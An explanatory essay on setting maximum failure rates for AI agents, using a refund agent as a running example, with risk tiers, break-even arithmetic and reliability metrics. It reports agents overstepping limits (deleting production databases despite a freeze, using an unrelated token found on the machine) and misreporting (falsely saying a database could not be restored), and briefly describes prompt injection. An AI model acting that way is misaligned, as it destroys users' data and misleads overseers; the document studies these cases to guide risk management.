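IMDA expects an agent to be more predictable if it follows a written procedure than if it uses its own judgement at every step. A refund agent told to check the date, check the order and then pay has few opportunities to act strangely, while one told to keep customers happy might promise vouchers that don't exist. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) instead counts autonomy towards the severity of a failure, along with how widely the harm spreads, whether it can be reversed and how likely the failure is to be detected beforehand. Both approaches make sense, because an agent that chooses its own steps is more likely to act oddly, and an odd action is more likely to take effect when no person is involved.

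Complex tasks offer more chances for error. A request to return a cracked kettle that arrived last week is fairly easy to decide. The decision is much harder if the customer bought three items at a discount, paid partly with a gift card and wants to return one after giving another to her sister. An agent could handle the first kind of request almost perfectly and still be unfit for the second, so the inventory should list them in separate rows.

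Exposure to hostile input matters because language models don't reliably distinguish their instructions from other text they read. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email or web page, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that reads only a handbook written by trusted colleagues has little exposure, while the refund agent reads messages from strangers all day. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate is a poor guide to current models, but the refund agent is still the more exposed of the two.

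IMDA's remaining factors concern the system around the agent. A company can inspect an agent it built more easily than one it rents from a vendor, and a single agent working through fixed steps is easier to predict than several agents that hand work to each other.

How often an agent repeats a task matters for severe failures as well as routine ones. Suppose each refund request carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that the agent discloses payment data. A small shop with 100 requests a month could expect one disclosure in about 83 years. The retailer, with 10,000 a month, could expect more than one a year. If the limit were one disclosure in ten years, the same agent would meet it at the shop but not at the retailer.

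How long an error goes unnoticed can matter as much as the error itself. Suppose the refund agent misreads the rule on gift cards, which account for 5% of requests, and gets all of those cases wrong. At $60 each, this costs about $1,000 a day. If a clerk spots the problem the next morning, the loss stops there, but if it lasts until a quarterly audit, the loss is about $90,000. Wrongly paid refunds may go unnoticed for longer than wrongly denied ones, because customers usually don't complain about getting too much money.

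Language models can make errors harder to notice by turning them into plausible text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents an agent system in which a logging bug saved an error page where news should have been. The model wrote an analysis of a supposed crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. No automatic check caught it. A simpler program would probably have delivered a blank page, which is easier to recognize as an error.

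### Why a tier for a whole sector can mislead

Working through ten or more factors takes effort, and some schemes offer a shorter route. Syed and colleagues sort deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure and give examples of each:

| Tier | Likely consequence of failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure, legal systems |
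| High | Significant but recoverable | Code deployment, HR, managing financial accounts |
| Moderate | Limited | Content generation, research assistance, scheduling |
| Low | Easy to check | Information retrieval, drafts that a person reviews |

The tier determines how much evidence the deployer needs. Critical deployments need a formal safety analysis and independent testers who try to make the agent misbehave, whereas a lightweight self-assessment may be enough for the lowest tier. The tiers are quick to use and make it harder for a hospital to convince itself that its agent is harmless. IMDA's factors have no cut-offs or rule for combining them, so a deployer that wants a particular answer can probably reach it. Neither scheme has much evidence behind it, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the development framework that uses their tiers.

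Deployers can choose the wrong tier if they go by their sector. Syed and colleagues place an agent that drafts clinical notes in the Critical tier, even though their design requires a physician to review every note and human-reviewed drafts are an example of the Low tier. Scheduling is an example of the Moderate tier, yet IMDA points out that wrong medical appointments can affect patients' health. The refund agent would belong in three tiers at once, because looking up an order is information retrieval, paying a refund is a financial action with a recoverable loss, and disclosing a card number does irreversible harm. Putting the whole agent in the top tier would make the retailer pay for a formal safety analysis of order lookups, while the middle tier would require too little evidence about how the agent handles card numbers.

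Dayos, an automation company whose case study IMDA published, avoided this problem by assigning a tier to each type of IT ticket. It scored each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as faulty connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

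The case study gives no error rates, so it shows that a company can work this way but not that the results are good. Dayos also classifies access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to the salary folder, an engineer can withdraw it an hour later, but the employee may already have copied the salaries.

### An inventory for three agents

The table below applies the inventory to three agents that could all use the same model: a calendar assistant, the refund agent and an agent with write access to a company's production database (the live one its business runs on).

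| Agent and action | Possible failure | Can staff undo it? | Who notices, and when? | Who bears the harm? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar: move an internal meeting | Wrong time | Yes | Colleagues, within hours | Colleagues | Routine |
| Calendar: invite an outsider | The title reveals planned layoffs | No | The outsider at once, the company perhaps never | Company and its staff | Severe |
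| Refund: pay a customer | Retailer did not owe the money | Partly | Perhaps nobody before an audit | Retailer | Routine |
| Refund: refuse a customer | Retailer owed the money | Yes, by paying late | Customer, within days | Customer | Routine |
| Refund: email a customer | Message includes someone else's card number | No | Recipient at once, retailer perhaps weeks later | The other customer | Severe |
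| Database: run a query | Website slows down | Yes, by cancelling it | Operators, within minutes | Website's users | Routine |
| Database: edit records | Thousands of addresses change | Only if the old values survive | Perhaps nobody until parcels go astray | Customers | Severe |
| Database: delete a database | Live data disappear | Only from a separate backup | Everyone, within minutes | Company and its customers | Severe |

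Most schemes would put the calendar assistant in a low or moderate tier, which seems right for moving internal meetings. Its users might accept one mistake in every 20 changes. Inviting an outsider needs a much stricter limit, unless the company removes the agent's permission to do so. For the database agent, even one mistake in 1,000 edits could be too many if a single edit can change every address. The 3% limit that suits the refund agent's routine decisions therefore can't be the minimum standard for the other two agents, or for the refund agent's own emails.

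### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds applications from plain-language requests. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The details come mainly from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

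The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he couldn't restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's documentation said that the function covered database changes, according to The Stack. The agent's messages about having panicked, which news stories emphasized, are poor evidence of what went wrong. A model asked for an explanation produces a plausible one, and this agent had just been wrong about a simple matter of fact.

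An inventory would have flagged that an agent doing development work could write to the production database, with only a written instruction against doing so. Lemkin complained afterwards that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. An entry on where the backup was and how to restore it would also have shown him that the damage was easier to reverse than it seemed that day, and spared him some of the alarm. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones automatically.

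The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026). PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. It was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the firms had no record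 of their bookings.

Crane wrote his account while the data were still missing, and Railway's version differs on two points. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project or environment existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups had disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab says Railway kept other backups elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Both men had reputations to protect, but they agree on the main facts: the token had far more power than its task required, and the deletion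 took effect immediately.

An ordinary list of the agent's tools might well have missed the danger, because nobody had given the agent that token. Crane had created it for managing web domains and says he didn't know it could delete anything. To include the token, the list would have had to cover every credential the agent could reach on the machine and what each one allowed. Most small companies wouldn't think to do that much work for a task in staging.

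Reversibility was easier to check. A deletion through Railway's dashboard could be reversed within 48 hours, but the same deletion through its programming interface was permanent. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread, concerns another customer who had lost a database about eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that the interface's documentation already described such deletions as permanent. Railway has since made deletions through the interface reversible for 48 hours too.

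The recovery also shows why the answer to "Can staff undo it?" should include how long undoing it would take. PocketOS got its data back after about three days, but a rental firm with customers queuing at its desk on Saturday morning needed the data within minutes.

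## Turning tolerance for error into a maximum failure rate

The retailer's inventory lists a wrong refund decision as a routine failure and a disclosed card number as a severe one, but it doesn't yet give a maximum rate for either. The retailer can weigh wrong refunds against the money the agent saves, so it sets their maximum rate by looking for the break-even point. Weighing disclosed card numbers against savings makes much less sense, so for those the retailer starts from how often it could tolerate a disclosure at all.

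### The break-even point for routine failures

The calculation needs three numbers: the saving per task (S), the loss per failure (L) and the failure rate of whoever does the job now (h). If the agent fails at a rate p, switching to it saves S on every task and adds (p − h) × L in losses on average. The agent pays for itself as long as the added losses are no larger than the saving:

(p − h) × L ≤ S, which gives p ≤ h + S/L

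For the refund agent, this comes to 2% + $4/$60, or 8.7%. Over a month the agent saves $40,000, which covers 667 wrong decisions at $60 each, on top of the 200 the clerks already make.

S should be what is left after paying for the model, the software around it and the staff who watch it. The retailer also has to measure h in the same way as p. If auditors check the agent's decisions more closely than anyone checked the clerks', the 2% measured for the clerks is probably too low, and the agent will look worse by comparison than it is.

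Lijo (2026) does the same calculation in reverse in *Counting the Bandages*, dividing the time a tool saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task to get a "break-even defect cost". A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. This version helps when an organisation knows an agent's error rate but has only a vague idea of what an error costs. For example, an agent that gets 3% of refunds wrong makes one more mistake per hundred requests than the clerks do, but saves $400 over those hundred. It is worth using as long as a wrong decision costs less than $400 on average, which the retailer may find easier to judge than whether the average is really $60.

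### What happens as the stakes rise

If a wrong decision cost $600, the same $40,000 would cover only 67 extra mistakes, and the limit would drop to 2.7%. At $6,000, it would cover about seven, and the limit would be 2.07%. As each mistake uses up more of the fixed saving, the agent's permitted failure rate approaches the clerks' 2%. It never falls below 2%, because on this arithmetic an agent that is cheaper than the clerks and makes mistakes no more often always saves money.

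Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, seem to contradict the view that higher stakes need higher reliability. They derive the lowest success rate at which an agent is preferable to a chat assistant. This is the assistant's success rate plus the ratio of the agent's extra cost per task to the average cost of a failure. When the agent has an extra cost, the required success rate falls as failures get more expensive, so they conclude that a few very costly failures favour using agents sooner.

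But their formula is the same as the break-even formula, except that it has an extra cost in place of the retailer's saving. The table gives the highest failure rate at which each kind of agent is worth using instead of the clerks.

| Loss per wrong decision | Agent saves $4 per request | Agent costs $4 more per request |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 8.7% | Never worth it |
| $600 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| $6,000 | 2.07% | 1.93% |

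An agent that costs more than the clerks is worth paying for only if it makes fewer mistakes, and each mistake it avoids saves more when mistakes are expensive. At $60 per mistake, even a perfect agent would prevent only $1.20 of losses per request, which doesn't justify paying $4. At $6,000 per mistake, a very slight improvement on the clerks justifies it. So as the cost of a mistake rises, the maximum failure rate rises for an expensive agent and falls for a cheap one, and both approach the clerks' rate.

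But people who say that higher stakes need higher reliability usually mean that the work has to be done well, whoever does it. The formula doesn't address this, because it takes the present failure rate as given. At $6,000 per mistake, the clerks' own errors would cost $1.2 million a month. Halving them would save $600,000 a month, so the retailer should look for a way to do that whether or not it buys an agent.

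Whether an agent saves money or costs more also determines which estimate of the cost of a failure is cautious. When that cost is uncertain, Alpay and Alpay recommend using the low end of the estimate and call this conservative. That is true for an agent that costs more, but for one that saves money the cautious choice is the high end, because it permits fewer failures. If the retailer thinks a wrong decision costs between $40 and $120, the low end would permit a failure rate of 12% and the high end only 5.3%.

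*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a set of experiments on teams of AI agents, provides some support for setting the limit according to how much harm an error does. In a task-assignment problem, the break-even accuracy rose from 65.5% when a wrong action carried no penalty to 77.9% at the largest penalty. For errors that could never trigger the penalty, it stayed at 26.1% however large the penalty was. An organisation that applies one limit to every kind of error will therefore be too strict about harmless ones, such as a clumsy sentence in the agent's reply to a customer, or too lax about damaging ones.

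*UpBench* (2025) adds a third option to the comparison, an agent with a person helping it. In its model, the agent alone is best for low-value tasks, the agent with help is best for higher-value tasks, and a person alone is best for the highest-value tasks. The result for the highest-value tasks depends on people still being more reliable than the agent at that kind of task, which an organisation has to check.

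### Why the retailer chooses 3% and not 8.7%

At a failure rate of 8.7%, the retailer would install an agent and gain nothing. At 3%, the agent makes 100 more mistakes a month than the clerks. Those mistakes cost $6,000, so the retailer keeps $34,000 of its $40,000 saving. The 3% limit rules out some agents that would have been slightly profitable, but it leaves room for error in the inputs to this calculation.

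An organisation knows an agent's failure rate only from a sample, so its estimate could be wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested a rule under which an organisation releases an AI system's answers without review only if there is enough evidence that the error rate is within the organisation's tolerance. On hard questions with a tolerance of 5%, the rule approved no policy for releasing answers in any of 30 repetitions, even with 800 expert evaluations. One of the policies had an observed error rate of only 1.48%, but there was not enough evidence that its true error rate was within 5%.

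The $60 is also uncertain, and it covers only the retailer's losses. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses loses the price of the kettle and perhaps an evening arguing about it. If this adds $50 to the average cost of a wrong decision, the break-even rate is 5.6%. If all these losses are twice as large as the retailer thought, the rate falls to 3.8%. If the clerks also spend so long on complaints that the saving shrinks to $2 per request, it falls to 2.9%.

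A 3% limit would still be acceptable if the first two of these disappointments happened, but not quite if all three did. The arithmetic doesn't require exactly 3%, and a more cautious retailer could reasonably have picked 2.5%. But 8% would have been hard to defend, because it leaves almost no room for any of these disappointments.

### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

The retailer has just decided what risk managers call its risk appetite. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Appetite* defines this as the types and amount of risk that an organisation is willing to accept, "on a broad level", in its pursuit of value. The retailer's board might say, "We accept somewhat more refund mistakes in return for lower costs, but we accept very little risk to customers' payment data." An engineer couldn't test an agent against that statement until somebody turned it into a figure for each kind of failure.

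Writers disagree about what to call the figure. TechTarget's *Risk appetite vs. risk tolerance* defines risk tolerance as the acceptable deviation from the risk appetite and illustrates it with a speed limit. Where the limit is 70 miles per hour, the police may stop only drivers doing 80 or more, a tolerance of up to 10. In those terms, the retailer might aim for 2.5% wrong decisions and tolerate another half a percentage point. NIST uses "risk tolerance" more broadly, in a sense closer to the retailer's 3% limit itself. Either usage works as long as the people who write the standard and the people who test against it use the term the same way. If the board writes "3%" as a target and the engineers read it as a limit, or vice versa, they will disagree about whether an agent that gets 3.2% of its decisions wrong passes.

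The distinction also helps decide who does what. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) separates the enterprise, where senior leaders are responsible for governing risk, from the organisations and systems below it. The retailer's board is the right body to decide that customers' data matters more than refund mistakes, but somebody who knows what a wrong refund costs should probably choose between 2.5% and 3%.

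TechTarget concedes that most risk decisions are harder to quantify than a speed limit and rely on subjective judgements. The 3% relies on them too. Writing it down still helps because a colleague can dispute the $60 or the $4, while "acceptable accuracy" is too vague to dispute.

### The limit for severe failures

The retailer tolerates one disclosure of payment data every ten years on average. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent handles 1.2 million requests in that time, so it may disclose payment data in at most one request in 1.2 million, or about 8.3 in 10 million. This limit is 36,000 times stricter than the one for wrong decisions. No practical test could confirm such a low rate, so most of the evidence will have to come from how the retailer designs the system.

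The break-even formula would have given a much weaker limit. Suppose a disclosure costs the retailer $500,000 in fines, letters and lost customers, and the clerks practically never cause one. Dividing the $4 saving per request by $500,000 gives eight disclosures per million requests, or about one a year. The retailer would break even on average, but only if every disclosure cost the same, and the cost is unlikely to stay at $500,000 after several years of disclosures.

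One disclosure in ten years is an average, so the first could come early and there could be more than one. If disclosures happen at random at the permitted rate, there is almost a 10% chance of at least one in the first year and a 63% chance within ten years. The chance of two or more in ten years is 26%. Before settling on the figure, the retailer should consider whether it could tolerate two.

If the retailer's business doubles, the limit per request has to halve to about 4.2 in 10 million. Otherwise, the retailer will be tolerating one disclosure every five years without anyone having decided to.

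A limit on frequency also doesn't account for how many customers each disclosure affects. An email that contains one stranger's card number counts as one disclosure, and so does an email with the whole customer table attached. Suppose the retailer has 100,000 customers and its agent meets the limit by causing one disclosure every ten years. The average customer's risk is one in a million per year if each disclosure affects one customer, but one in ten per year if each affects all of them. The retailer should therefore include size in the limit. For example, it could tolerate one disclosure in ten years only if a single customer is affected, and set a far lower rate for anything bigger.

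### From a limit for the task to a limit for each step

The 3% limit applies to the whole refund, which takes several steps. An engineer can use it to calculate how reliable each step must be. If a task has n steps, the steps fail independently and any failure spoils the result, then each step's success rate must be the nth root of the rate required for the task. For 99% success over 20 steps, each step must succeed about 99.95% of the time (0.99^(1/20)). When failures are rare, dividing the permitted failure rate by the number of steps is almost as accurate (1% / 20 = 0.05%). At 95% per step, the agent would finish only 36% of 20-step tasks correctly. The kettle refund had four steps, so each would need to succeed about 99.2% of the time to reach 97% overall.

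*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task an agent can handle from its success rate per step. If that rate is p, the longest task the agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with a 99.9% success rate per step can complete a 693-step task half the time. If the organisation requires 99% success, the same agent can handle only ten steps. Quoted task lengths often assume 50% success, which makes them of little use for setting a minimum standard.

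This arithmetic overstates the failure rate when mistakes are repaired along the way. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, but checks after every step catch and repair 99 out of 100 errors. The remaining errors affect 0.05% of steps, and the agent completes 99% of its 20-step tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a system completed more than a million steps without an error by splitting the task into tiny pieces and reducing errors at each one. This approach works for tasks that can be split up and checked this way. The retailer can easily check whether an order number belongs to the customer who is writing, but it is harder to check whether the customer is telling the truth about the kettle.

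In other ways the arithmetic is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple job of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in that experiment got fewer than half of its runs right. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later, even when the task was no longer. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar decline in long agent runs, from 58% accuracy per step in the first third to 44% in the last. An engineer who tests single steps from a fresh start and multiplies the results will probably overestimate how often the whole task succeeds.

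*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and rarely recovered. An average success rate per step would describe these agents poorly.

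It is also unclear what to count as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a run with 98 agent actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A 99% success rate for the run requires about 99.99% per action if all 98 count, but 99.5% per change is enough if only the two changes count. Counting only changes is closer to what the organisation cares about, though a wrong lookup earlier in the run can still cause a wrong message at the end. The retailer should therefore hold the agent to the limit for the whole refund and use the limits per step only to find which part needs work.

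Extrapolating from lower success rates doesn't help either. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. On that assumption, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of METR's figure, and the length for 99% would be about a seventieth. Ord gave up the assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the chance of failure falls as a task proceeds. Two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length for 99% differ by a factor of 20.

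Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data can't support Ord's new conclusion either. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the danger can appear to decline in the combined curve even when it is constant or rising within every task. Whichever is true, the retailer needs a failure rate of 3% or less, and it can only check that by measuring its own refund tasks at that level.

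### Losses too large to average

Expected cost is a good guide when losses are numerous, are small compared with what the organisation owns, and don't all happen at once. Wrong refunds usually meet these conditions, but some other failures don't.

A small firm with $1 million in assets might use an agent that saves it $480,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million in damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, so the firm's expected gain is $280,000 a year. But the firm also has almost a 10% chance of going bankrupt within ten years. Bankruptcy would end the savings, so the firm can't count on receiving the average gain over many years.

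The owners may not see the problem, because they can lose only the $1 million. They would calculate an expected damage of $10,000 a year and consider the agent a bargain, but somebody else would bear the remaining $19 million. For failures of this kind, the firm should limit the possible damage, for instance by capping what the agent can pay out, before it worries about the exact probability.

### One misreading, repeated all day

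The break-even formula uses only the average failure rate and does not account for how failures are grouped. The retailer gets about 333 requests a day. If the agent gets 3% of them wrong independently, it will make about ten wrong decisions a day and rarely more than 20. Another agent might make no mistakes for 32 days, then misread a revised policy and get every request wrong on the 33rd. Its average failure rate is also 3%, but the retailer loses $20,000 in one day. If each wrong decision cost $6,000, the loss would be $2 million.

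There is good evidence that agents' failures come in groups. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's data, in which the same agent attempted the same task several times. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of these sets, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. This is partly because tasks differ in difficulty, but either way, an agent that fails at a certain kind of request will probably fail at it again.

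This affects customers as well as the retailer's accounts. If a clerk wrongly refuses a customer, the customer can write again and will probably reach a different clerk, who has no particular reason to make the same mistake. If the same agent reads both messages, it may well repeat its first answer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the problem on a larger scale, where several banks use the same model to decide on loans and all wrongly reject the same person. Applying elsewhere then helps much less than one would expect. The harm can also fall mostly on the same groups of people.

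It also limits what the retailer gains by having a second copy of the model check the first. *The Horizon Gap* mentions a study of systems that monitor AI agents, in which three different monitors did 2.4 times as well as three copies of the same monitor using the same amount of compute.

The retailer can deal with grouped failures by keeping the 3% limit and also limiting how many wrong decisions a single cause may produce before somebody notices. It could set this second limit at 50 wrong decisions, which would cost $3,000. An agent that got every request wrong would reach 50 in under four hours, so a check at the end of each day would be too slow.

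### Harm to people who never agreed to it

The break-even formula counts a dollar lost the same whoever loses it. If the retailer leaves out its customers' losses, L is too small and the limit is too lax. That mistake is easy to make, because the person choosing to delegate often has the least to lose. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and an AI system that costs nothing to run succeeds at 65%. Because the institution loses more from a failure than the worker does, delegating can be attractive to the worker but bad for the institution. Similarly, the retailer's customers may lose more from a wrong refusal than the retailer does.

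Counting everyone's losses corrects the calculation, but the retailer still keeps the saving, and the customers who lose money they were owed never agreed to the trade-off.

Businesses often impose risks on people without asking them, and there is a fair case against requiring consent for every small risk. A retailer's delivery vans could hit any pedestrian in town, and a rule that required every pedestrian's consent would get rid of vans altogether. But the retailer doesn't get to decide how dangerous its vans may be. There are speed limits and licences, and a pedestrian who is hurt can claim compensation. Those rules exist partly because the retailer's willingness to take risks is irrelevant to what pedestrians should have to put up with.

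An organisation's tolerance for error can justify a stricter limit on harm to others than outside rules demand, but not a looser one. Suppose two retailers use the same agent and serve the same kind of customers, but one has cautious owners and the other has owners who like taking risks. The second may reasonably accept more wrong payments, since it is risking its own money. But it has no better reason than the first to expose customers' card numbers, because those numbers matter just as much to its customers.

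For refunds, the retailer can act on this by splitting its 3% limit between wrong refusals and wrong payments. If the clerks' mistakes are half wrong refusals and half wrong payments, customers already face wrong refusals in 1% of cases. The retailer could hold the agent to the same 1% for wrong refusals and allow 2% for wrong payments. The total would still be 3%, but the retailer would bear all the additional mistakes it accepts in return for its saving.

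Payment data is harder, because no such split is available and the harm falls almost entirely on customers. NIST says that the risk remaining after an organisation takes precautions directly affects end users and other people, and that documenting this risk will inform end users about possible harm. The retailer could publish its limit of one disclosure in ten years so that customers who thought it too high could shop elsewhere, but this would do little for past customers whose card numbers are still in the database.

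## Testing whether an agent meets the minimum

The retailer can check its 3% limit on wrong decisions with about a week of requests, if it chooses and grades them well. Its limit on disclosures of payment data is too strict for any practical test to confirm.

### What to measure

The retailer can check the agent against the 3% limit just by counting wrong decisions. But the count doesn't show whether the agent would decide the same request the same way tomorrow, or how well it would handle a slow database or an oddly worded message. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics to address such questions, grouped under their four dimensions of reliability. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

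| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether the runs cost about the same time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
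| Robustness | Environment | The same, when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same, when somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches actual success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both at once, from the squared error of the confidence |
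| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when it did break one |

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and calculates p̂, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², and the metric is the average over all tasks. If the agent decides the kettle request correctly in three runs out of five, the score is 0.04. Four correct runs give 0.36, and five give 1. Zero correct runs also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an early draft of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. Consistency scores quoted from that draft are too low.

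For calibration, the tester asks the agent how confident it is in each result and sorts the tasks into groups by confidence:

Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, ȳ_b is the share of the group that the agent got right, and c̄_b is its average stated confidence. Suppose the refund agent is 95% confident about each of 60 decisions and gets 57 right, and is 80% confident about each of another 40 and gets 24 right. Its accuracy equals its confidence in the first group but is 20 percentage points lower in the second, which contains 40% of the decisions, so calibration is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92.

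An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of its decisions are wrong. If it reports 97% confidence in every decision and is right 97% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk find the 3% that are wrong. Discrimination is therefore a separate metric, defined as the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

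The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

The harm severity metric weights mild violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and severe ones at 1. It equals 1 minus the average weight over the tasks with a violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out when they average the other three dimensions, so that the average does not hide a rare catastrophe, and they treat any worsening in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

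But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always mildly, scores 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks but does severe harm each time. The retailer should therefore count severe violations separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same metrics but advises against any composite score. It also tells testers to count the forbidden actions that the agent attempted but a control blocked. Without that count, a payment cap could hide that the model keeps requesting $50,000 refunds.

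For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability to the twelve metrics.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers who want refunds, cancellations or changed bookings, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state.

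Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness set as low as possible. The researchers then had another model reword each task in five ways, using the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write. They also changed date formats and field names, and made tools fail at random.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton University lists the current scores of all 15 agents:

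| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The discrimination scores are the most discouraging for a retailer that hopes to send doubtful cases to a clerk. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its stated confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The least accurate agent scored fairly high on outcome consistency, at 0.80, presumably because it failed the same tasks every time. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones.

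Most agents coped well with failing tools but less well with reworded requests, a result Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. The fault test may have been too easy. It triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the software retries each failed call up to three times before returning an error. Only about 2% of calls would then have returned an error to the agent.

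*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite pattern. Agents that handled reworded instructions well were brittle when the structure of the task changed. But the researchers made larger changes, such as moving the description of a software bug into a separate issue-tracking tool or adding decoy functions. An agent may well cope with a renamed field and still fail after the retailer replaces its order system, so the retailer should test the changes it expects.

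The study has other limitations, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It used two benchmarks and only one set of supporting software for each. A language model judged the safety violations, and nobody tried to attack the agents. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, although *New Paper* says the researchers fixed the list before running the experiments.

### Whether better models make these metrics unnecessary

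A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and complete confidence in its answers is always justified. One could therefore argue that developers should focus on making models more capable and not treat reliability as a separate goal.

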